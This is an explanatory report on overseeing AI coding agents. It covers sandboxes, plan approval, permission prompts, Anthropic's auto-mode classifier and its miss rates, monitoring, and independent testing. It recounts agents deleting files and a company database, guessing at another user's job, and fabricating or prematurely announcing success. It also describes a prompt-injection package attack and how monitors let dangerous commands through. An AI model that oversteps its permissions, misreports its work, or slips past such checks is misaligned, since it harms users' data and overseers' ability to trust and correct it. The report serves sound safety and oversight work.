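Letting the agent write only to the mirror, with the live project set to read-only, would have stopped this. A sandbox could have enforced that limit, but Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs. Without WSL2, the developer could have run the agent from a separate Windows account that had no permission to change the live files. Even a working sandbox would have failed if it allowed writes to the live project. A list of forbidden commands would probably have failed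 too, because the agent deleted the files with a script it had written.

A recent backup on another machine would have reduced the loss to an inconvenience, though it wouldn't have prevented the deletion. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticized the lack of such a backup.

Neither Antipov nor SC Media UK mentions a permission prompt, so it isn't clear whether there was a human approval step. If a prompt did appear, the developer would have needed to know how the script handled junctions to see the danger.

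### A checklist before giving an agent access

A team can test most of these limits in an afternoon, and should test them again whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential. A person should run the tests using throwaway files and accounts. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test that destroyed real data.

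| Check | Test |
|---|---|
| The agent can change only the files it needs | From the agent's environment, try to change a dummy file outside the permitted folder, first directly and then through a link. Both attempts should fail. |
| The agent can contact only approved sites | Try to open a site that isn't on the list. The connection should fail. |
| No stray credentials are within reach | Hide a fake token in an unrelated file, then search everything the agent can read. The search should find the fake and nothing else that the task doesn't need. |
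| The agent's credentials fit the task | Use them to try to delete an empty test volume. The service should refuse. |
| Staging can't reach production | From staging, try to log in to the production database with the agent's credentials. The login should fail. |
| The team knows what its list of forbidden commands misses | Try to delete a dummy file with the usual command and then with a short script. If the script works, rely on another limit. |
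| The agent can't touch the backups | Use its credentials to try to delete a dummy backup, which should fail. Then restore the latest real backup on a separate machine and check that the data is complete. |
| Every critical "never" in the instruction file has an enforced limit behind it | Name the limit for each one. If there is none, add one or keep the agent away from that system. |

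## Approving the agent's plans and actions

Even a well-confined agent needs some access that it could misuse. An agent that tidies up a codebase has to be able to delete things, so someone or something must decide which deletions to allow.

In one incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out the ones that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. A team could catch this mistake in three ways:

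| Method | How it would work here | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | The agent proposes deleting the shared branches, and the user corrects the plan before anything happens | Exposes a misunderstood goal early | The agent may improvise later |
| Permission prompts | The agent asks to run the delete command, and the user refuses | Lets a person stop any single action | People stop reading after dozens of harmless requests |
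| Action classifier | An AI model compares the command with the user's request and blocks it | Doesn't get tired | The user may never have stated the limit that matters |

Claude Code supports all three, and users can combine them.

### Agreeing on a plan first

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a plan. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the tool normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan, send it back with comments, or approve it. When approving it, they choose whether to check each edit themselves or leave the remaining checks to the classifier. If they started the session with the option of bypassing permission checks, Claude Code doesn't enforce the block on edits, and the agent is only instructed to plan first, which it might not do.

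Planning jointly with an agent often takes several rounds. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed questioned the agent's choices, asking, for example, why it had proposed two components when one might do. When the agent kept misunderstanding, one developer wrote the crucial piece of code and told the agent to build on it. They planned this way partly because changing a plan is easier than changing finished code. Another developer had learned "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would make an important technical decision in one place, forget it hours later and decide differently somewhere else.

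Developers also split large tasks into parts that they can test separately. If a shop wants to accept a second currency, for example, one part might store a currency with each price, another might convert the amounts, and a third might show the result on the receipt. Each part should touch only a few files, so an unexpected change stands out and a failed test points to a small amount of code. The agent also has fewer details to guess. Someone still has to test the parts together, because the conversion code can pass its own tests and then receive prices in cents when it expects dollars.

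It is hard to know how much detail to give an agent. People leave out what seems obvious to them, including requirements for security and speed. One interviewee gave the example of a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The agent wrote code for exactly that route, but the developer wanted the length of the break to be adjustable. Spelling everything out avoids such misunderstandings but can take so long that using an agent no longer saves time.

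An approved plan is also weak evidence of what the agent did. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database after hitting an unexpected credential problem, which would probably not have been in a plan written beforehand. Several interviewees still treated the plan as an accurate record when they reviewed the work, and judged the result by how good the plan had looked.

### Approving each action

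Permission prompts cover improvised actions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, they appear before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The drawback is that there can be hundreds of prompts a day.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company takes this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex. The high approval rate doesn't prove this, because careful users would also approve nearly every prompt if nearly every action were harmless. The comparison with plans is also weak. The option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", so many rejections probably came from users who saw no danger and just wanted a different design.

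Users' efforts to avoid prompts are better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, nearly all for harmless actions. An allow-rule lets every command that matches a pattern run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a program can do the same damage.

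Other users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses nearly all permission checks. Anthropic's documentation says to use this mode only in isolated environments, where it can be a reasonable choice, but the 25% figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones on, say, a laptop that stores passwords.

The 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users hadn't already silenced. The silenced prompts were presumably the most repetitive, so the rest probably deserve more thought than average, yet users still approve almost all of them.

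### A test with a planted dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to find out how well people catch a dangerous request. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The vendor recorded each tester's answer.

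Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Auto mode, Anthropic's name for Claude Code's action classifier, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
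|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers to the classifier as a second check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The gain is small partly because the testers refused only about 5% of the commands the classifier had allowed, compared with about 15% of those it had blocked. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses rather than 6, so some commands probably looked harmless to both.

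Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for the low score, since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. Showing people fewer prompts may therefore improve their attention without making them good at catching dangerous commands.

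The testers may have had no reason to care, because they weren't working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a database had been deleted. Someone protecting their own customers' records would probably read more carefully, but the study can't show how much more. It also can't show how trained reviewers, or people told to look for dangerous commands, would perform.

The vendor collected the answers, but Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that did better in it. The choice of commands could also have made the classifier look better than it is, if some were considered "clearly dangerous" because they resemble the examples in its rules. Anthropic doesn't list the commands it used, so outsiders can't check this.

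Even so, a flaw in the study's design would have to be very large to account for the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The classifier very likely does catch more than people who click through prompts in someone else's project, though it still let through 116 dangerous commands, or 11%. The study also measured only missed dangerous commands. Because every planted command was dangerous, a useless classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

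### How the classifier decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic describes a fixed order:

1. The user's own rules apply first. A deny rule blocks an action, an ask rule forces a permission prompt, and a narrow allow-rule lets the action run.
2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder need no further check, with a few exceptions such as Claude Code's own settings.
3. The classifier checks everything else, mainly shell commands and network connections.
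4. If it blocks an action, the agent receives a notice and looks for another way to do the job.

The classifier is a language model that receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations because they could make a dangerous command sound reasonable. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could plant instructions. It uses a separate scan to warn the agent about suspicious content.

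This protection also limits what the classifier can verify. Suppose a user says "cancel my job" and the agent moves to cancel job 123, a number it got from a search. The classifier can't read the search results, so it can't confirm that job 123 belongs to the user. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent chose the job with the closest matching name, which could have been somebody else's. Under its rules, the classifier should block such a guess.

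Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes a built-in "hard deny" rule that no user request can override. The rule covers data exfiltration, which means sending code or secrets to an outside destination that the organization doesn't trust. A user who wants to send the data anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

Most other rules are "soft", meaning they block an action unless the user has asked for exactly that action. They cover actions such as deploying to a live system or force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of the code. A request to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but a general request like "clean up the repo" doesn't. Users can also set limits in conversation, such as "don't push until I review". These limits can be lost when Claude Code summarizes a long conversation to save space, so a permanent ban belongs in a deny rule.

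After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. The session's safety then depends on a person reading the kind of prompt that most testers approved. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

The check also offers almost no protection against bad code. Anthropic explains that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because the user can inspect and reverse them later. An agent can therefore introduce a rounding error into every customer's bill without being blocked. Auto mode replaces manual approval of actions, but someone still has to test and review the code.

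### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions and found that it blocked 0.4% of safe actions, or about one in 250. These mistaken blocks usually do little harm because the agent tries again in a different way.

The low rate comes from checking in two stages. A quick filter first flags actions, erring on the side of blocking. A slower check then uses step-by-step reasoning to reconsider whatever was flagged. The filter alone would block 8.5% of safe actions. The slower check removes most of these false alarms but also clears some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. In 52 real cases where an agent had overstepped, the filter alone missed 6.6%, while the two stages together missed 17%.

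The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated a vague request as consent. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to force-push.

These results are for an early version that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the current one normally uses Sonnet 5. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, retested it and found that its miss rate on synthetic attacks had fallen from 12% to 7%.

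Cursor, the maker of the agent in the PocketOS incident, has a comparable system. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that its classifier can open files before deciding. Opening them should improve some decisions, because a command like `python script.py` might be harmless or disastrous depending on what the script contains. But the classifier may then read text written by an attacker, a risk that Anthropic tries to avoid by withholding file contents.

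Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once. The 4% includes justified blocks, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%. Cursor has made the system the default for new users, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it lets through.

### Does auto mode make real work safer?

Anthropic also had a model review real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

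This comparison is weaker than the one with paid testers because nobody assigned users to a mode at random. Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the people using it may have had more to lose. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag a larger share of sessions in one mode, the ranking of the modes could reverse across all sessions.

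The comparison is also with typical users, some of whom barely read the prompts. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026) calls auto mode a better solution than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He worries more about prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode, so auto mode's classifier had very little left to stop.

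Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests. The download program then steals every file it can reach. The command looks like ordinary setup, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could recognize the attack. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

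The most detailed criticism so far concerns ordinary requests with no attacker involved. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the permission-checking classifiers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as canceling jobs and deleting old files. The requests were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete outdated experiment files without saying whose, when the answer key permitted deleting only the user's own.

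| Classifier | Allowed actions outside the permitted scope | Blocked permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. These rates are far worse than Anthropic's, but they measure something different. Deleting a colleague's old test file is out of scope but not "clearly dangerous". The tasks were also chosen for their ambiguity, whereas Anthropic's 10,000 tool calls came from everyday work.

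The errors also had more to do with missing information than with the classifiers' intelligence. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule against the action appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A careful person with the same information couldn't have known the rule either, though they could have asked. Switching to stronger models didn't solve the problem. Claude Code's results appeared better with Claude Opus 5.5 only because the model refused to give detailed verdicts, and Claude Code treats those refusals as blocks.

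Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to specify what the agent was allowed to change. When the classifiers checked the same actions again, they missed 8% to 26% of the forbidden ones, down from 67% to 92% without the added sentence, and blocked only 2% to 3% of the permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted a forbidden action.

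The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions may not be. Still, the result suggests that writing explicit limits into the plan would help. For example, "delete only my own branches, and only on this machine" gives both the agent and the classifier a limit to follow. The best time to write such limits is while agreeing on the plan, when users seem most willing to object.

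### The new default, and what people should still approve

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. Enterprise customers initially had to opt in, but this changed with version 2.1.283 for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in starting mode from that release onward, without restricting it to particular plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirms that this applies "on every plan". Version 2.1.283 was already out by 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) described the new default in *Claude Code Modes Compared*.

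Enterprise administrators can still choose a different starting mode or turn auto mode off. On 22 October, Anthropic announced a rollout across most Claude apps and promised to email these administrators before auto mode becomes the default for their organizations. Given the scope of the rollout, the promise probably concerns apps other than Claude Code. Companies that keep Claude Code from sending usage data may also see more prompts. According to a changelog from Anthropic (2026), since 6 November Claude Code in such setups generally asks about or denies any action that Anthropic's servers can't check.

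Despite the new default, Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In Anthropic's own study, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, so the advice makes sense only if the reviewer is more careful than the testers were, understands the system and has few enough requests to study each one.

Ask rules make this possible without bringing back all the other prompts. By default, auto mode lets an agent push ordinary changes to the main branch, the shared version of the code. If a company automatically deploys whatever reaches that branch, such a push can change the live system without anyone's approval. An ask rule for pushes, an example Anthropic gives, prompts the user each time, and the classifier can't answer for them.

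## Watching the agent work and interrupting it

When an agent works without permission prompts, a person can still stop it partway through, but only if they notice something is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood a request can spend half an hour on the wrong task without attempting anything an action classifier would block.

### What a supervisor can see

Most coding agents display a log of their tool calls. The log is the best guide to what the agent has done, but it grows quickly. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents producing about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Reading everything would take a person six to nine times as long as the agent took to write it.

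Many agents also display their reasoning, a running explanation of what they are trying to do. This explanation can expose a wrong assumption before the agent acts on it, but it isn't always accurate. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that the agent was wrong about its own reasons around 10% of the time, and that its confident tone made these cases hard to spot.

A supervisor can check an agent's running time and spending with almost no reading. If a deployment that normally takes three minutes is still going after ten, something is probably wrong. A sudden rise in spending may mean that the agent is repeating a failed repair. But neither figure reveals an agent that is doing the wrong thing quickly and cheaply.

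*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 57% watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, so at least 37% watched without logging or auditing.

People who watch an agent work may not understand what they see. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 people at a large technology company who use coding agents or similar tools daily. Ten often watched for errors and wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly found the logs illegible, and one regularly failed to notice that the agent had finished, even while watching for it.

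### What makes people step in

Developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly intervened because the agent was doing the wrong work. The most common reasons were that it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

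Dangerous commands may be rarer than misunderstandings, and other safeguards may stop some of them first. Still, relying on watching the agent to prevent a sudden disaster would be unwise. The PocketOS agent deleted the company's database in nine seconds, too fast for someone who had looked away for a moment to stop it.

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. The developers usually stepped in because an agent had finished, asked a question, hit an error or taken longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but they were the signs developers missed most often. An agent that has misunderstood the task may show none of these signs until it finishes.

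### Correcting the agent or starting again

Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found it inefficient and unreliable to pause an agent after a mistake, explain the problem and let it continue. One said that the agent "doesn't get back on track" even with the right information, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start over. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of respondents often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

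A likely reason is that the model still receives the earlier conversation, including its mistaken assumption and any failed repairs, and the correction is one message among many. Another interviewee noticed that after 30 minutes to an hour an agent would start doing "random things" they hadn't asked for, and blamed the amount of accumulated context.

Research on agents' failures gives some support to restarting an agent rather than correcting it. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports that agents usually continue after a decisive error, even when they can no longer succeed, and that prolonged repair rarely helps. Some then fabricate a successful result instead of reporting failure. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) reports that even powerful models had trouble handling users' interruptions during long tasks on websites. Websites differ from codebases, though, and neither paper directly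 compares correcting an agent with restarting it.

Restarting after every mistake would be wasteful. In *Failure as a Process*, the agent made and recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs. A reasonable compromise is to correct a small, recent mistake once, and to restart if the correction fails or the agent keeps trying variations of the same repair. The new prompt should include whatever the failed attempt revealed. Restarting the conversation doesn't undo changes to files or databases, so the developer needs to restore the last good version of the work first.

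### How often people interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of how people actually supervise coding agents. It draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software.

Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from the moment the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed.

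Experienced users gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It adds that some of the rise in auto-approval may come from users gradually changing a default they disliked. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, but new sessions now start in auto mode, so the same comparison could look quite different today.

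### Do experienced users really monitor the agent?

Users can interrupt an agent more often without paying closer attention. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. Longer turns also leave more time for interruptions. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting during one turn, the chance during a turn twice as long is almost 10%, even if they pay no more attention per minute. Anthropic notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

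The reasons for interrupting are more informative. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the table below, the last column is an interpretation, and the last row was calculated by subtraction.

| Why the user interrupted | Share | Had they been following the work? |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Probably |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Not necessarily; a clock may be enough |
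| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | At least partly |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | At least partly |
| To change the requirements | 5% | Not necessarily |
| Other reasons | 32% | Unknown |

In only about a third of interruptions is the supervisor clearly correcting a problem they spotted. The true share could be higher, because some of the unlisted reasons may also be corrections. The sample also isn't limited to experienced users, so it can't show whether their interruptions are better informed than beginners'.

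The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, by contrast, rarely watched the agent work, and the few who looked at logs or reasoning mostly skimmed them. Both findings can be true, because a user who interrupts 9% of turns still leaves the rest alone, and an occasional glance is enough to notice an agent that is stuck or working on the wrong file. The interviewees also had little to watch because their tasks were small.

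*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers nearly 18,000 logged sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Claude Code users interrupted 4.5% of turns, but once the agent had stopped, they objected to the result after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting it or reporting a failure. This fits the interviews, in which developers mostly judged finished work.

Most likely, many experienced users check on the agent now and then and respond to obvious signs of trouble. This is weaker supervision than "active monitoring" suggests. Anthropic argues that oversight rules should focus on whether people can intervene effectively. We can't tell from interruption rates whether they do, because the rates leave out mistakes that nobody noticed in time.

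### How many actions have a human involved

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made through its API, nearly half of them in software engineering. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer.

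Human involvement was visible in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because experienced users may do more of the complex work.

These API figures depend on Claude's classifications. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying data, though they checked the method against internal data where they could. Claude's labels of "no human involvement" were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled human involvement where there was none, for instance because a transcript contained a person's message that the agent was only analyzing. Anthropic therefore treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. However, the classifications don't cover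 any review that took place later in a customer's own system.

The 0.8% is a share of actions, not jobs, so it is less reassuring than it seems. If every job consisted of 124 harmless actions and one irreversible one, only 0.8% of actions would be irreversible, but every job would include one. Some of the actions also came from tests and simulations, which Claude couldn't reliably tell apart from real use.

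### Constant watching, check-ins or questions from the agent

Watching continuously gives a person the best chance of catching a problem nobody anticipated. Watching a 45-second turn takes very little time, but watching a 45-minute turn uses up much of the time that delegation was meant to save. Participants interviewed by Pu and colleagues often felt that watching wasted their time, yet those who switched to something else lost focus and found it hard to resume where they had left off. Constant watching makes most sense for short, risky operations, such as changing the layout of a live database.

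Another option is to have the agent stop at agreed milestones, for example before it starts on the payment code. This limits how much work it can build on a mistake. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey in which 11 of 21 developers preferred check-ins at key milestones, while 2 wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. It also cites a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints along the way to confirming everything at the end. These preferences don't show that milestones catch more mistakes.

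An agent may also fail to check in when it should. Shukla and colleagues compared Claude Code with Hedwig, their own agent, in which a separate program decides when to stop and check in. They gave Claude Code the preferences of a cautious developer in its instruction file. A language model acting as judge decided that 4 of 11 changes needed a check-in. Claude Code stopped for two of them but missed the other two, both changes to how other code calls a function, which its instructions had told it to raise. Hedwig stopped for all four, plus two that didn't need it. For a more permissive developer, Hedwig stopped four times when no check-in was needed. Eleven changes are too few to rank the two agents, but the missed check-ins are another example of an agent not following a written instruction.

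Unnecessary check-ins can waste a lot of a developer's time if they interrupt other work. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. Unless the matter is urgent, it may be better to let the agent wait until the developer reaches a natural break.

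The third option, letting the agent ask when it is unsure, takes the least attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped itself most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), followed by clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13%) and getting approval before acting (11%).

Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked questions more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of turns. Their data come from early adopters working on public projects, which may explain some of the difference, but the difference is too large to assume that Anthropic's finding holds for every group.

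The bigger problem is that an agent can't ask about a misunderstanding it hasn't recognized. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 sessions and found 16,118 cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 27% of these cases, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Nearly half of those misreadings began when the developer left out an important detail and the agent made a plausible guess. For example, a developer who asked for "pagination" wanted numbered pages but got a page that scrolls forever.

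In 23% of the cases, the agent misreported its own work, for example by announcing success too early. An agent that reports a broken job as finished won't ask for help with it. Tang and colleagues also found that 91% of visible resolutions required the user to correct the agent explicitly. Agents probably correct themselves more often than that figure suggests, because the researchers counted only problems that a developer had complained about.

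Questions from the agent therefore work best as an addition to fixed milestones. A limit on time or spending adds a safeguard that doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Wu and colleagues surveyed developers and found that 63% of those who had stopped agents for using too much time or money wanted a check-in when usage exceeded expectations, compared with 20% of the others.

### One person, several agents

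Waiting for one agent gives developers a reason to start another. Of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed, eight typically ran three sessions at once, and their individual maximums on their own machines ranged from three to eight.

Suppose a developer has one agent adding a second currency to the payment code, another fixing the export button and a third updating the documentation. The developer spends five minutes with each in turn, reading its latest output and giving it instructions.

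At 10:05 the developer leaves the payments agent. A minute later, the agent assumes that the database stores prices in dollars, but it stores them in cents. The developer returns at 10:15, skims a long log, sees that the agent's tests have passed and moves on. The tests rely on the same wrong assumption, so they don't reveal it. At 10:30 the developer tries a purchase and gets a receipt for $4,000 instead of $40. The error is now 24 minutes old, and the agent has built the currency conversion and the receipts on top of it.

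The delay grows with the number of agents. If each visit takes five minutes, these are the waits after the developer leaves an agent:

| Agents running | Until the first look back | Until the second look, if the first misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 5 | 20 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 8 | 35 minutes | 75 minutes |

One difficult visit can delay all the later ones. If the developer spends 20 minutes with the documentation agent instead of five, they first return to the payments agent at 10:30 instead of 10:15. Many agents will have finished long before the next visit, since the median turn is under a minute. An error in a finished result does less damage than one the agent keeps building on, provided that someone checks the result before using it.

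A dashboard can direct attention to the agents that need it. Long and colleagues built one that flags questions, errors, delays and completed work, and added tools for planning tasks and recording what each agent has done. They tested the system with 16 developers at their company, who worked on short coding projects with and without it. When using the system, participants completed 63% more tickets (small assigned tasks) per minute, ran about one more agent at once at their peak, and reported spending less effort keeping track.

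But they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. With only 16 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The higher output also doesn't show that people caught more mistakes, because the tasks didn't require them to review the code. In the currency example, such a dashboard could easily have shown the payments agent as running normally until the developer tried the purchase.

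## Testing what the agent produced

In the currency example, the payments agent's tests passed because they contained the same mistake as its code. A passing test shows only that the code gave the answer the test's author expected for the inputs the author chose. That answer may be wrong, and the code may fail on other inputs. So how much a passing test proves depends heavily on who wrote it and what they based it on.

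### A rounding error that survives its own test

Suppose a shop lets customers pay in three monthly installments, and its accountant notices that an order for $100 brings in only $99.99. The code counts in whole cents, and `//` divides and rounds down:

```python
def installments(total, n):
    return [total // n] * n
```

For 10,000 cents, the code returns three payments of 3,333, and one cent goes missing. The accountant's complaint goes to a coding agent, which adds a cent to the last payment and writes a test using the amount in the complaint:

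```python
def installments(total, n):
    share = total // n
    return [share] * (n - 1) + [share + 1]

def test_no_missing_cent():
    assert sum(installments(10000, 3)) == 10000
```

The test passes, and the agent reports that it has fixed the error. But the fix works for $100 only because dividing $100 by three leaves exactly one cent over. An order for $90 leaves nothing over, so the customer now pays $90.01. An order for $110 leaves two cents over, so the shop is still a cent short. With three installments, the old code and the new code are each right for one total in three, though not for the same totals.

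A colleague who hasn't seen the repair writes a test from the shop's own rule, which is that the installments must add up to the order total and differ by no more than a cent:

```python
def test_installments_match_order():
    for total in range(1, 50001):
        for n in range(2, 13):
            parts = installments(total, n)
            assert sum(parts) == total
            assert max(parts) - min(parts) <= 1
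```

This test is set up to try every total up to $500 with two to twelve installments, and it fails almost immediately. For an order of two cents in two installments, the agent's code charges three cents. A correct version spreads out however many cents are left over:

```python
def installments(total, n):
    share, left = divmod(total, n)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (n - left)
```

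The colleague's test covers far more cases, but the agent could easily have written a loop too. More importantly, the colleague started from the rule, while the agent started from one example of the rule going wrong.

### Checks that depend less and less on the agent

The table lists five kinds of check, starting with the one that depends most on the agent's understanding of the task.

| Check | Where the expected result comes from | What happens with the faulty repair |
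|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent wrote | The agent's reading of the request | They pass |
| Existing tests | Earlier work on the same code | They fail if one covers a total such as $90 |
| Tests someone else wrote from the requirement | The requirement | They fail |
| Trying the product by hand | A person's idea of what a customer should see | The person finds the fault if they pick the right total and add up the payments |
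| Release to a small share of users | Real orders | The team finds the fault if someone compares charges with orders |

Tests written by the agent take almost no effort to produce, and they are worth keeping because they can catch a later change that breaks the repair. A team can check that they test the repair by running them on the original, broken code, where they have to fail. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes using this check to grade agents' work for a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. A test that passes both before and after the repair gives no evidence about it. The installment test meets this standard because the old code collects 9,999 cents instead of 10,000. However, a test can meet the standard and still be too narrow.

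Existing tests mainly show whether the agent has broken something that used to work, such as the $90 order. They are independent only as long as the agent does not edit them. An agent that can edit the test files can change an expected $90.00 to $90.01, so any edit to an existing test needs an explanation. Existing tests also cover little of a new feature, because nobody had a reason to test it before.

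Writing tests from the requirement takes the time of someone who understands it. A second agent can write them with less human time if it sees the requirement but not the code, though it may misread a vague requirement in the same way as the first agent.

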